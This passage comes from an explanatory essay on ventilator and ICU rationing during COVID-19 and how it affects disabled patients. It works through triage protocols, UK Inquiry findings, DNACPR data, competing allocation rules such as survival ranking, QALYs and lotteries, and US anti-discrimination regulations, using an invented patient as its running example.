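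Hospitals received a second document, dated 13 January 2021, as an emergency standard of care, and the public again learned of it through a leak. It ranked patients by their risk of dying within 12 months. At the first level of shortage, doctors would give lowest priority to patients whose risk was above 80%. The limit fell to 50% at the second level and 30% at the third. If the invented patient's only risk were the 40% chance of dying despite the tube, she would be under the limit at the first two levels and over it at the third.

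This improved on a list of diagnoses because it tied priority to an outcome that doctors could later check. But disability organisations objected that it still relied on the frailty scale and that the province had again written it without proper public consultation. An online calculator estimated the risk of death from doctors' entries. Such a calculator makes decisions more consistent, but it also repeats any error about disabled patients in every hospital that uses it.

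Ontario never put either protocol into effect, so both are good evidence of what officials were prepared to do, but not of what happened to patients.

### What happened at the bedside

UK policy never changed during the pandemic. If a unit was full, doctors were supposed to make the same decision as usual and send the patient to another hospital. Summers and Suntharalingam report that English hospitals transferred 2,152 critically ill patients for lack of capacity between December 2020 and February 2021, compared with 68 in the same months a year earlier.

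Even so, Summers and Suntharalingam think it likely that some units were overwhelmed at times and that individual doctors there raised the threshold for admission, consciously or not. They describe two studies that suggest this.

The first, by Doidge and colleagues, compared admissions at the peak of the first wave with those before and after it. Patients admitted at the peak were younger and less likely to have depended on others for care before their illness, but their lungs and kidneys were in worse condition. We would expect this pattern if doctors were reserving beds for the people most likely to recover, but it could also occur if more older patients received breathing support on ordinary wards, as many did, or if more of them declined intensive care.

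From March to December 2020, the second study followed 142,540 hospital patients with COVID-19, most of them from the UK. Patients were less likely to be in intensive care during surges than between them, and the difference was greater for older people. Deaths on ordinary wards were highest when older patients were least likely to get into intensive care, so some of these patients might have survived with an intensive care bed.

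Doctors had learned a lot about COVID-19 by the summer, but patients were again less likely to be admitted to intensive care in October than in June and August. Better treatment cannot easily explain that change. However, crowded wards are dangerous in themselves, and patients who arrived during a surge may have been sicker. The studies are moderately good evidence that patients had less access to intensive care when hospitals were busiest. They are weak evidence about why, and neither shows that a doctor turned anyone away because of a score.

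The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that some patients did not get into intensive care "despite their serious condition", but it does not give a number.

Much of this did not appear in official bed counts. On 23 January 2021, 5,509 of England's 6,305 intensive care beds were occupied, so about one in eight appeared to be free, but the total included improvised beds, and each nurse was looking after up to three patients instead of one. An AI advisor that relied on a hospital computer system's count of available beds would have treated the invented patient's case as an ordinary treatment decision, when her doctor might have been choosing between patients.

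### DNACPR notices

During the pandemic, some patients received a DNACPR notice, an instruction not to attempt resuscitation, without being asked. Staff could also misread the notice as ruling out intensive care.

Several witnesses told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that patients or their families had learned of a DNACPR notice only after the patient had left hospital or died. The Inquiry also heard reports of inappropriate notices. These accounts are strong evidence that such cases occurred, but they don't show how common they were. The best figures come from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England. Its 2021 report, *Protect, respect, connect*, covered 9,679 DNACPR decisions made since 17 March 2020 for people in the care of 2,048 social care providers. In 508 cases (5.2%), nobody had agreed the decision in discussion with the person, a relative or a carer.

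The providers supplied these figures, and some may not have known what a doctor had discussed with a resident. The survey also did not cover decisions made in hospitals for people who had no care provider. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower, but even one in 20 is high for decisions about whether to try to restart someone's heart.

Professional bodies and the regulator had warned as early as spring 2020 against applying resuscitation decisions to whole groups of people. *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026), a critical blog post, reports that the Inquiry returned to the subject in its October 2026 report on the care sector, calling such decisions unacceptable if they were based on age or disability, or made without assessing the person individually.

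### The Inquiry's recommendations and the deadline

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on health care on 19 March 2026 in *Module 3 Report* (Hallett, 2026). Two of the ten recommendations are directly relevant to the invented patient. The Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* gives both in full.

The first calls on the UK government and the devolved administrations to publish a UK-wide framework for allocating adult intensive care if a pandemic fills every bed. The governments must involve the public as well as doctors, lawyers, ethicists and regulators. The framework must have clear triggers, based at least partly on a measure of strain such as CRITCON, and must explain clinicians' legal and professional duties. Governments must test it in pandemic exercises, keep reviewing it against patient data during a pandemic, and report publicly on any use of it.

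The second recommendation is a single standard process across the UK for finding out and recording what patients want, including decisions about resuscitation. The Inquiry's example is ReSPECT, a summary plan for emergency care that many hospitals already use. If the invented patient had filled one in at home, a doctor who had never met her could see that she would accept the tube, rather than having to guess her wishes from her wheelchair.

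The Inquiry wanted a plan and timeline for the framework within six months, by 19 September 2026. The UK government responded on 14 September. The announcement of the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) refers to "further actions" on the ten recommendations, but does not mention a plan or timeline for the framework. The date of the response alone therefore does not establish that the government provided them by the deadline.

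The position of the devolved governments is even less clear. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* covers the UK government's response to each recommendation and is due to include separate assessments of the devolved administrations in late 2026. Until governments publish the framework, a UK hospital that buys an AI advisor has no official national rule for it to apply when beds run out.

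### Faults to look for in a protocol

The same faults recur in plans from different countries, and most of them are visible to a careful reader before anyone uses the plan.

1. It excludes people by diagnosis. Look in the appendices as well as the main text, and for phrases such as "advanced neuromuscular disease" or "severe cognitive impairment".
2. It counts long-standing disability as frailty or acute illness, and makes no adjustment for what a patient scores when she is well.
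3. It leaves the period of survival vague. "Long-term benefit" lets in guesses about life expectancy, and sometimes about quality of life.
4. It lowers a patient's priority because she needs treatment for longer, without acknowledging whom this affects.
5. It doesn't protect equipment that patients bring from home.
6. It has no clear trigger, or the trigger is a count of beds that ignores whether there are nurses to staff them. Someone should be responsible for declaring that rationing has begun and that it has ended.
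7. It allows limits on treatment to do the work of triage. Warning signs include resuscitation decisions for whole groups, and pressure to sign a refusal.
8. Old versions are still in circulation. Search for the protocol as a hurried doctor would, and check which version comes up, including in any software that uses it.
9. Its authors consulted disabled people late or not at all. Alabama took down its old plan, NICE corrected its algorithm and Ontario withdrew its first draft only after disabled people or their representatives had objected.
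10. It doesn't require staff to record who was refused treatment and why. Without that record, nobody can find out afterwards whether the protocol was fair, or whether anyone followed it.

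## Choosing a rule when there are too few beds

A hospital that fixed all ten faults in its protocol would still have to decide what the protocol should achieve. It could aim to save the most lives, save the most years of life, or give everyone a chance, and the same patients can rank differently under each aim.

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three people will die without it. The first is the invented patient, who has a 60% chance of survival, a life expectancy of 15 years and a survey weight of 0.40. The second is a man of 45 with no disability, who has a 60% chance, 30 years and a weight of 0.95. The third is a woman of 78, who has a 45% chance, 8 years and a weight of 0.80.

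| Rule | Invented patient | Man of 45 | Woman of 78 | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 60% | 60% | 45% | The patient or the man, who tie |
| Expected life-years | 9 | 18 | 3.6 | The man |
| Expected QALYs, survey weights | 3.6 | 17.1 | 2.9 | The man |
| Equal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | Any of them |
| Lottery weighted by survival | 36% | 36% | 27% | Any of them |

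In the weighted lottery, each patient's chance of winning is her chance of survival divided by the sum of all three patients' chances of survival, so the invented patient's chance of winning is 0.60/1.65, or 36%.

Quality weights do not change the order here, because the man's extra years already put him first. Even the patient's own rating of 0.90 would give her only 8.1 QALYs against his 17.1. But if the survey weight for her health were below 0.32, she would fall behind the 78-year-old woman as well.

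If 100 hospitals each faced this choice, the rules would produce these results on average.

| Rule | Survivors | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival, with a coin toss for the tie | 60 | 1,350 |
| Life-years or QALYs | 60 | 1,800 |
| Equal lottery | 55 | 1,020 |
| Lottery weighted by survival | 56 | 1,080 |

In this example, counting years saves no additional people, but it gains 450 years of life by settling every tie in the man's favor. The equal lottery saves five fewer people. Weighting the lottery by chance of survival saves only about one of those five, because the woman of 78 still gets more than a quarter of the ventilators.

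### The case for each rule

Ranking patients by their chance of survival is meant to save as many lives as possible. It values every life equally, so nobody has to judge whose life is better. Persad (2020), in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, points out that many ethicists accept this aim even though they reject utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. Many people outside ethics seem to accept it too. In focus groups that Persad cites, more than 70% of participants in Maryland and 85% in a smaller Texas group thought the chance of survival was relevant. But the woman of 78 can object that the rule gives her no chance of a bed, even though she would have a nearly 50% chance of surviving with one.

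The argument for counting life-years is that someone who would have lived another 30 years loses more by dying than someone who would have lived another 8. At least half the participants in both places thought life-years were relevant. If they count, though, the invented patient is certain to be denied a bed in what would otherwise be a tie, because her disease shortens her life.

A "fair innings" rule gives priority to people who have not yet lived a normal lifespan. Bagenstos (2020), in *Who Gets the Ventilator?*, observes that many people who would give priority to the young hold this view, and do not think hospitals should maximise the years of life saved. The rule puts the woman of 78 last but treats the two 45-year-olds alike, however long each can expect to live.

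The utilitarian case for counting quality of life is that a year matters because of what it contains. According to Persad, *Equality or Utility?* (Savulescu, Cameron and Wilkinson, 2020) argues that utilitarianism requires considering quality, and that maximising the number of lives saved is not utilitarian. The argument is most persuasive for patients who will never regain consciousness. Under a rule based only on survival, such a patient with a 61% chance of living would get the bed ahead of the invented patient, who has a 60% chance. Persad accepts that quality judgements come closest to being justified in these rare cases. For everyone else, the utilitarian argument supports counting how well a life goes. The 0.40 doesn't measure that, so a utilitarian who wanted good evidence about the invented patient's life would have to ask her.

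In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues advised against using quality of life or QALYs because doctors in an emergency have too little time and information. An AI advisor would weaken the objection about time, since it could attach a weight to every patient in seconds, but the doctors would still know nothing about how each patient's life actually goes. Persad also argues that quality judgements are likely to contain unjust biases, which greater speed would not remove.

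Other frameworks combine several aims. White and colleagues proposed giving each patient up to four points on each of three principles: saving the most lives, saving the most life-years and giving people an equal opportunity to live through life's stages. *Proposed intensive care unit triage models lack predictive validity for hospital mortality*, a cohort study of such models, explains that the points are added up and patients with higher totals get lower priority. Adding the points trades the principles against each other one for one, so an extra point for a worse chance of survival is offset by one point fewer for more expected years of life. It is hard to say why they should trade at that rate.

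In 2020 Douglas White and Bernard Lo published a framework that added points for life-shortening conditions to points for organ failure. They revised it that April, after critics argued that it broke discrimination law. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Critical Care in Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy, has two main goals, saving lives and equitable access, and includes an individual assessment of each patient.

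Lotteries avoid ranking people. They give the invented patient the same chance as anyone else, and no bias in a prediction can reduce it. Persad replies that somebody still has to decide who is eligible for the draw, and a lottery can't settle that. First come, first served is also a kind of lottery, but it favors people who live near a hospital and can get there quickly. The focus groups broadly rejected both lotteries and first come, first served.

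### Do survival predictions wrong disabled people?

In spring 2020, the legal scholars Persad and Bagenstos disagreed about which rule to use, in a debate that also included the disability rights advocate Ari Ne'eman. All three rejected judgements about quality of life. Neither scholar was neutral, since Bagenstos represented people who had filed complaints against several protocols, and Persad had helped write the advice from Emanuel and colleagues.

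Bagenstos argues that a hospital may refuse a ventilator because of a disability only if the disability would stop the treatment from working or would soon kill the patient anyway. Anyone else who could benefit should remain eligible, even if another patient's chances are better. The hospital can then choose by lottery or by another method that does not depend on disability.

One of Bagenstos's reasons is that doctors' forecasts may contain the same bias as their views about quality of life. Another is that disabled people sometimes die earlier because of discrimination and poor care, so giving them lower priority for that reason adds to the harm. He points out that few people would ration ventilators by race or wealth, although both help to predict how long people live. He also blames the shortage on political decisions in which disabled people had too little say, and objects to making them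 bear most of the burden.

Persad replies that researchers can check a survival forecast against what happens, but not a judgement about quality of life. Bagenstos had used the example of a bus company that may turn down a blind driver because blindness makes safe driving impossible. Persad extends the example to epilepsy, which only makes safe driving less likely, and notes that organ transplant programmes already consider the chance of survival. Persad sees no reason why the political causes of the shortage should justify saving fewer people, but prefers short-term forecasts, partly because injustice affects long-term life expectancy.

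For the three patients, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Neither would favor the man for his 30 years over the invented patient's 15, so the two would tie. The positions would differ if her weak breathing muscles reduced her chance of survival to 50%. Persad's rule would then give the ventilator to the man, while Bagenstos's would give both patients an equal chance of getting it. Over 100 such choices, a coin toss would save 55 people and Persad's rule would save 60.

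Persad also claims that ranking by survival would probably save more disabled people than a lottery. In his example, 20 patients have a 50% chance of survival, another 20 have a 10% chance, and there are 20 ventilators. On average, ranking saves 10 people and a lottery saves 6. Even if all 20 patients with poor prospects are disabled and only 5 of the others are, ranking saves slightly more disabled people, an average of 2.5 compared with 2.25.

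In this example, ranking saves only slightly more disabled people than a lottery does. If *d* is the number of disabled people among the 20 with good prospects, ranking saves 0.5*d* disabled people and a lottery saves 0.25*d* + 1, so ranking saves more of them only if *d* is more than 4. The result also depends on accurate forecasts. If the patients with supposedly poor prospects really had a 20% chance of survival, and bias had hidden this, the lottery would save 3.25 disabled people and ranking only 2.5, although ranking would still save more people in total. Persad considers the example's assumptions unfavorable to his own position, because disabled people in group housing were more likely to catch COVID-19 and many patients with poor prospects have no earlier disability.

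Bagenstos also replies that discrimination law protects individuals, so an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex cannot excuse it by hiring other women. According to Persad, Ne'eman appeals to solidarity among disabled people. Persad answers that people whose disabilities do not affect their survival should not have to share the risk of those whose disabilities do. Persad adds that people who would die under a lottery cannot organise against it because they do not know beforehand that they will lose.

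If a forecast is accurate for people with the patient's disability, Persad has the better argument. The patient loses priority because the ventilator is less likely to save her, without anyone having to judge her life worth less. But a rule's total benefit to disabled people as a group does not justify denying a ventilator to a patient whose own forecast is wrong. Few models have been tested on enough people like her to rule out such errors, so Bagenstos's distrust of the evidence deserves more weight than his objection to comparing chances at all.

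### Patients who need the ventilator for longer

Suppose the invented patient would need the ventilator for 20 days and the man for 10. If the shortage lasted, the hospital could treat two patients like him in the time it took to treat her, and would expect to save 1.2 people instead of 0.6. This assumes that the second patient arrives on day 10 and that no other ventilator becomes free, which a hospital may not be able to predict. Persad reports that Ne'eman would keep a place for someone who needs twice the usual time, even though he accepts that two later patients may die as a result.

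Wolf and Hensel (2011) took a position between these two in *Valuing lives*. They accepted rules based on good evidence about short-term survival or time on a ventilator, but rejected judgements about quality of life. In their view, a disabled patient who needs some extra time on a ventilator can plausibly ask for it as an adjustment, but her claim weakens as that time increases. They also regarded SOFA as an objective measure of organ function, which is harder to accept now that its way of counting stable disabilities is better known.

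Hospitals could also reserve part of the supply to serve both efficiency and equity, as Hellman and Nicholson (2021) propose in *Rationing and Disability*. In Persad's example, a hospital might give 16 ventilators to patients with good prospects and draw lots for the other 4 among everyone still waiting. This would save about 8.7 people, compared with 10 if all the ventilators were assigned by ranking and 6 if all were assigned by lottery, and everyone would have a chance of getting one.

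### Testing the rules on real patients

Two protocols with similar aims can give priority to very different people. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied New York State's guideline and White and Lo's original framework to 40,439 intensive care admissions from 2014 and 2015 in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*. All the patients had received a ventilator, so the researchers could see what happened to those a protocol would have given the lowest priority.

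| | New York State | White and Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions given lowest priority | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| Survival to hospital discharge in that group | 39% | 56% |
| Share of all ventilator hours used by that group | 10.5% | 5.0% |

Only 655 admissions were in the lowest group under both New York's framework and White and Lo's, or 18% of New York's lowest group and 38% of White and Lo's. Agreement measured by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20. New York's lowest group included 1,434 admissions that White and Lo's framework gave the highest priority.

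Some of this disagreement is deliberate, because New York's guideline is based on short-term survival and White and Lo's also counts conditions that shorten life later. But 56% survival in a lowest-priority group is close to the invented patient's 60%. A hospital that refused those patients would have turned away many people who could have lived, and freed only one ventilator hour in 20. In a severe shortage, it would soon have to refuse people in the middle group too.

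The patients did not have COVID-19, and Wunsch and colleagues had to guess some diagnoses from the records. These limits affect the exact percentages more than the main finding, since a hospital applying a protocol would also have incomplete records. Small technical choices also mattered. Using the worst test results from the first day instead of the first results changed the SOFA score in 60% of admissions. New York's published guideline had no category for a score of exactly 7, so the researchers put those patients in the top group. Anyone turning the guideline into software has to make a similar choice, and the hospital may never know about it.

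*Winning the Lottery* applied several protocols to nine hypothetical patients and found that whether a patient got a ventilator depended on where they were. One was a 57-year-old man with late-stage multiple sclerosis and a SOFA score of only 2, so his priority depends almost entirely on whether a protocol counts his long-term illness.

Simulations can also estimate how many lives each rule would save. *Protocols for Scarce Resources Draw on Ethical Principles, Empirical Data*, an article for clinicians, describes one by Parker and colleagues. They repeatedly drew two patients from a group of ventilated COVID-19 patients in the Chicago area and used each protocol to choose between them. SOFA alone and a protocol combining several principles each saved more lives than a lottery. Choosing the younger patient saved more lives than SOFA alone, but far fewer of the oldest patients survived. Age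 was probably a good predictor because COVID-19 was much more dangerous for older people, so the same rule might do worse in another emergency.

Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, compared a lottery, ten-year age bands, SOFA alone and the protocols of New York, Maryland and Colorado. The choice of protocol mattered most when there was about one bed for every two patients, according to their *Correction* (2024) to the paper's figures. This makes sense, because the choice makes less difference when almost everyone gets a bed or when there are too few beds for any rule to save many people.

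Protocols that saved more lives also tended to save more life-years, so the choice between those two aims may matter less across a whole population than the three invented patients suggest. It can still decide whether someone like the invented patient with good short-term prospects but a shortened life expectancy gets a bed.

The simulation also shows how a vague phrase becomes a number. Maryland's protocol gives patients one to four points for their SOFA score and adds three if they are likely to die within a year. A patient in the best SOFA group who is likely to die within a year therefore gets the same score as a patient in the worst group who is not. Herington and colleagues had no doctor to judge this, so they used a score based on recorded illnesses and chose 12 as the cut-off. An AI advisor would need a similar cut-off, and somebody should have to justify it.

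The predictions themselves are also open to doubt. The cohort study of triage models concluded that the proposed models did not predict hospital deaths well enough. *Simulating crisis triage* points out that most protocols use only the SOFA score from the day of triage, while others check whether the patient is getting better or worse.

In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (2021), Roy, Showstark and colleagues studied 2,554 COVID-19 patients in the same hospital system as Tolchin and colleagues. Black patients again had higher scores but were not significantly more likely to die, so Roy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use SOFA to ration care. But their main analysis compared patients with the same score. If SOFA had exaggerated Black patients' risk, they should have died less often than white patients in that comparison,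 and after adjustment they did not. The study is therefore weak evidence that Black patients' scores were wrong.

### Broad groups and a lottery for ties

These results support ranking patients by short-term survival, but only in broad groups. A forecast may be good enough to separate a 50% chance of survival from a 10% chance, and ignoring that difference in Persad's example meant saving six lives instead of ten. A forecast is rarely good enough to separate 60% from 55%, especially for a patient with an uncommon disability. Patients within a group should therefore have an equal chance of a bed, or a chance weighted by something the public has agreed on.

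The width of the groups is also a value judgement. If the top group starts at 50%, the invented patient and the man tie and the 78-year-old woman comes last. If it starts at 40%, all three enter the draw, and about five more people die in every 100 such choices. An advisory committee for the State of Oregon agreed that every triage rule involves value judgements and that none has universal support. It found that survival to hospital discharge was the most commonly recommended basis.

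Oregon's 2024 guidance uses that basis and breaks ties with "equitable chances", a lottery that gives better odds to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. If the invented patient's address gave her one and a half times the man's weight in the lottery, she would have a 60% chance of getting the ventilator and he would have a 40% chance. The Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* records support as well as doubts, with people asking how hospitals would get the data in a crisis, how the lottery would treat someone who was homeless, and what it would mean for disabled people. A neighbourhood score is a crude guide to one person's disadvantages, and it does not record whether she is disabled.

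Such a lottery can work in practice, at least for a drug. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes how a US health system of 35 institutions used one to distribute 450 doses. More doses went to people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods than in an unweighted draw. Black people were also more likely to win a dose, but less likely than white people to accept and receive it. A hospital choosing who gets a ventilator may have only minutes, so it would need the software and neighbourhood data ready beforehand.

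### Should a high rating of her own life raise her priority?

The first reason to count the hypothetical patient's own rating of 0.90 is respect for her. It seems only fair to let her opinion of her life raise her priority if survey respondents' opinions can lower it. Persad agrees that a patient's view of her quality of life deserves deference. A utilitarian could add that someone who loves her life loses more by dying than someone indifferent to his.

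A hospital that defers to her about her own life still doesn't know how that life compares with another person's. Another patient might be miserable but get a rating of 1.00 because he is terrified of dying and won't give up a single day for better health. The hospital can't use his 1.00 and her 0.90 to judge who gets more out of living, because each rating reflects only how much of their own life that person would trade for better health.

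Patients would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the invented patient competes with a man who has the same 60% chance and the same 15 years. She honestly rates her life at 0.90 and scores 8.1 QALYs, while he says 1.00 and scores 9. If he has exaggerated, she loses the ventilator because she told the truth. Once patients understood the rule, most would say 1.00, and a lower rating would mainly show that a patient had not understood it. Researchers can check survival forecasts against later deaths, but they have no comparable way to detect an inflated rating.

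Honest answers would create a different unfairness. A modest person might call a good life "fair" and lose the bed to someone who calls a similar life "excellent". A depressed man with the same prognosis as the invented patient might rate his life at 0.30 and be credited with 2.7 QALYs, although he wants to live and treatment for depression might change his answer. A patient who is unconscious, or who has never been able to communicate, has no rating. An AI advisor that used patients' conversations to estimate how much they valued life would also favor those who speak fluently and confidently.

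So a patient's rating of her own life should neither raise nor lower her priority. If a protocol already includes quality weights, it should drop them for everyone rather than replace only hers.

### What her account can still do

If the invented patient refuses the tube, the man gets the ventilator and the hospital doesn't need a rule to choose between them. If the woman of 78 declines, the weighted lottery gives each of the others a 50% chance instead of 36%. Because refusals can make rationing easier, hospitals should be careful about how they obtain them. A staff member who has no part in the ranking should ask all three patients what they want before anyone ranks them.

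She can also correct the facts behind her score. For example, the triage team may not know that she recovered quickly from earlier pneumonias. If her specialist confirms this and the team raises her estimated survival from 50% to 60%, she ranks equally with the man, without anyone having to compare the value of their lives.

Scores are harder to correct when the people deciding have never met the patient. The University of Pittsburgh's policy gives triage decisions to a separate team, so that doctors do not have to choose between their own patient and a stranger. Persad would also hide details that do not affect treatment, including irrelevant disabilities. That may reduce bias, but the team could also miss a lifelong condition that has distorted the patient's score. Someone has to decide which disabilities are relevant before the team sees the file, and the patient or her surrogate should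 be able to check what was left out. Oregon's guidance now recommends including someone with disability expertise on the triage team and advises against routine use of the Glasgow Coma Scale.

Some of the hypothetical patient's requests may be for adjustments, such as a longer trial before the team judges that treatment is failing. Her weak muscles might make her improve more slowly than others who will also recover. New York's guideline calls for reassessing patients after 48 and 120 hours. When Wunsch and colleagues applied it, 28.3% of the patients still being considered at 120 hours dropped to the lowest priority.

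Bagenstos argues that hospitals must take reasonable steps to help disabled patients qualify for treatment. Persad agrees when the help is not scarce, but when it is scarce, wants evidence about the effect on other patients. Giving her a letter board or an interpreter takes nothing from the man of 45, so the hospital has little excuse for not providing one. Someone else might die if she gets extra days on the ventilator, so the team would need evidence that those days are likely to help her.

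Finally, she can appeal. After disabled people and others commented on its draft, Oregon changed its guidance to allow spoken requests, which matters to a patient who cannot hold a pen. She could argue that the team used the wrong facts, ignored an adjustment or did not follow the published rule, but she could not win by showing that she values her life more than the man values his. The hospital has to decide in advance who reviews an appeal and how quickly, because once the man is on the ventilator, correcting a mistake would mean taking him off it.

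## What the law forbids and requires

If a hospital ranked the hypothetical patient by QALYs, she could object to the ranking itself, which might be unlawful, as well as to the facts in her file. The laws of the United States, Germany and the UK generally allow a hospital to consider whether she will survive her pneumonia, but not to treat her life as worth less because she is disabled. They are less clear about whether a hospital may consider a disability that slightly lowers her chance of survival.

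### Refusing her a ventilator in the United States

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibits disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including almost every US hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) updated its regulations under this law in May 2024. The section on medical treatment (45 CFR 84.56) bars a hospital from denying or limiting treatment because of bias about a patient's disability, a judgement that she will be a burden on others, or a belief that her life has less value or is not worth living. The hospital also may not refuse to treat a separate condition that it would treat in a similar patient without the disability.

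Pneumonia counts as a separate condition even if the patient's weak muscles helped to cause it. If the hospital has a free bed and normally ventilates people with a 60% chance of survival, it would break the rule by refusing her because her life "scores 0.40". The official explanation published with the rule, HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), gives a similar example, in which a physician who would normally ventilate a patient with pneumonia refuses to ventilate one who also has Alzheimer's disease because of his supposedly poor quality of life.

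Doctors can still refuse on medical grounds if current knowledge or the best available objective evidence shows that the treatment is not appropriate for this patient. HHS accepts refusals of treatment that has no chance of achieving its physical purpose, but says a hospital generally cannot refuse because a patient will need continuing support or may not return to her earlier state. Her doctors should therefore tell her about the 20% chance of a permanent tracheostomy, but they could not withhold the tube because of it.

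The rule does not require staff to give treatment that a patient refuses, but it forbids them to discriminate in how they seek consent. For example, a hospital may not keep asking a disabled patient to accept a do-not-resuscitate order if it would not keep asking a similar patient without a disability. An AI advisor that prompted staff to discuss treatment limits whenever it detected a wheelchair user could cause such a breach, even if each conversation was polite.

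### Ranking her when beds run out

Section 84.56 also applies to crisis standards of care. HHS's explanation of the rule extends to the whole country many of the principles behind its 2020 agreements with individual states. A hospital may not exclude everyone with a diagnosis unless treatment would be futile for all of them, and may not lower a disabled patient's priority because her long-term life expectancy is shorter. The invented patient's life expectancy of 15 years, against 30 for the man of 45, should therefore not lower her priority. Lowering it because she needs the ventilator for longer can also be discrimination. She may be entitled to an adjusted SOFA score and a longer trial of ventilation.

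The explanation is harder to apply if her weak breathing muscles reduce her chance of survival from 60% to 50%. HHS writes that giving disabled people lower priority can be unlawful if their disability "does not impact short-term mortality", which implies that a hospital may consider a disability that does affect it. But the next sentence allows this only if the condition is so severe that it would prevent the treatment from working or the patient from surviving until, or shortly after, discharge. With a 50% chance of survival, she is far from meeting that standard. The hospital could therefore put her behind a man with a 60% chance under the first sentence but not under the second. Persad and Bagenstos disagreed about much the same question, and the regulation's text does not settle it.

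An official explanation of a regulation also carries less weight than the regulation itself. DREDF recounts that in April 2025 HHS announced that a passage about gender dysphoria in this document "does not have the force or effect of law". HHS could say the same about the passages on SOFA and life expectancy. The invented patient would then have to argue her case from the regulation's more general wording.

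### Tools that discount added years

Section 84.57 of the Code of Federal Regulations deals directly with QALYs without naming them. A hospital may not decide who gets a service, or on what terms, with a tool that treats an added year of life as worth less because the patient is disabled. The ban covers tools used through contracts and licences, so the hospital remains responsible for an AI advisor it buys.

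The invented patient had more expected years of life than the man with a 50% chance of survival, but the survey weights ranked her below him. A hospital that gave him the bed on that basis would violate the section.

HHS rejects two defences the hospital might offer: that QALYs were only one step in the decision, and that they favor disabled people when a treatment improves quality of life. Using the patient's own rating might not solve the problem. HHS takes no position on whose ratings should supply the weights, but if her years counted at 0.90 and another patient's at 0.95, the tool would still discount hers.

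The section leaves several uses of weights and predictions open.

- Quality-of-life weights can still measure improvements in health. HHS declined to ban this because it often benefits disabled people. Rehabilitation that raised the invented patient's weight from 0.40 to 0.60 could still receive credit for the improvement. But a hospital that used her low quality of life to deny her treatment would probably violate section 84.56.
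- Researchers can still calculate QALYs. However, a state Medicaid agency could break the rule if it took a drug price from a study that discounted disabled people's added years. A hospital could make the same mistake if its advisor retrieved such a study and used the result to decide who gets treatment.
- Methods that value everyone's added years equally are probably lawful. That should include evLYG, though HHS declined to approve or ban any method by name.
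- Survival predictions estimate how likely someone is to live, not what her life is worth, so section 84.57 doesn't cover them. If the model's 60% is wrong for people with muscular dystrophy, the patient would have to rely on section 84.56 or on the general rules about reasonable modifications and criteria that screen out disabled people.

Section 1182(e) of the Affordable Care Act, which AAFA (2023), a US asthma and allergy charity, quotes in a comment letter, sets an older and narrower limit. It prohibits the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a research funder, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the Secretary of HHS from using such a threshold to decide coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. It would not stop a hospital from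 ranking two patients by QALYs, so section 84.57 matters more to the invented patient.

In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act, but the Senate did not. The bill would have extended the ban to other federal health programmes. Campaigners were still arguing in 2026 about whether a new ban should also cover evLYG. Any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

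### The rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, on grounds that include race, age and disability. The regulations under it, published in the Federal Register (2024), include a rule on "patient care decision support tools" at 45 CFR 92.210. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the definition of these tools covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, so the rule still applies if a hospital replaces an AI advisor with a printed SOFA table.

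Since May 2025, this rule has required hospitals to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure disability, age, race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Hospitals should therefore identify any model that takes the Clinical Frailty Scale or wheelchair use as an input. Substitutes for such inputs, such as the number of home-care visits, are harder to spot, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to models that use them.

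Hospitals may find it harder to get the information they need about AI tools. According to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, HHS proposed in December 2025 to stop requiring certified health software to provide "model cards", which describe how an AI tool works and what its limits are. HHS planned to finalize the change in August 2026. A hospital can still require model cards in its contract with the supplier.

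### Challenges to the US rules

Sections 84.56 and 84.57 have so far survived a lawsuit that could have removed them. Texas and other states asked a federal court to strike down the whole 2024 regulation under Section 504. The states that remained in the case then settled with the government, and their *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (Texas, Alaska, Florida and HHS, 2026) lists the provisions they agreed to remove. All concern serving disabled people in the "most integrated setting", usually the community rather than an institution. The judge approved the settlement on 23 September 2026, and DREDF confirms that the rest of the regulation is unaffected.

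The judge dismissed the remaining claims without prejudice, so the states could bring them again. HHS lost a similar dispute in *Bowen v. American Hospital Association* (1986), when the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the department's regulations on treating disabled newborns.

The present administration has separately changed the Section 504 regulations. HHS's proposal, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*, has the same title as the 2024 rule but revises only a paragraph on gender identity disorders. HHS has since released the final version, according to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026).

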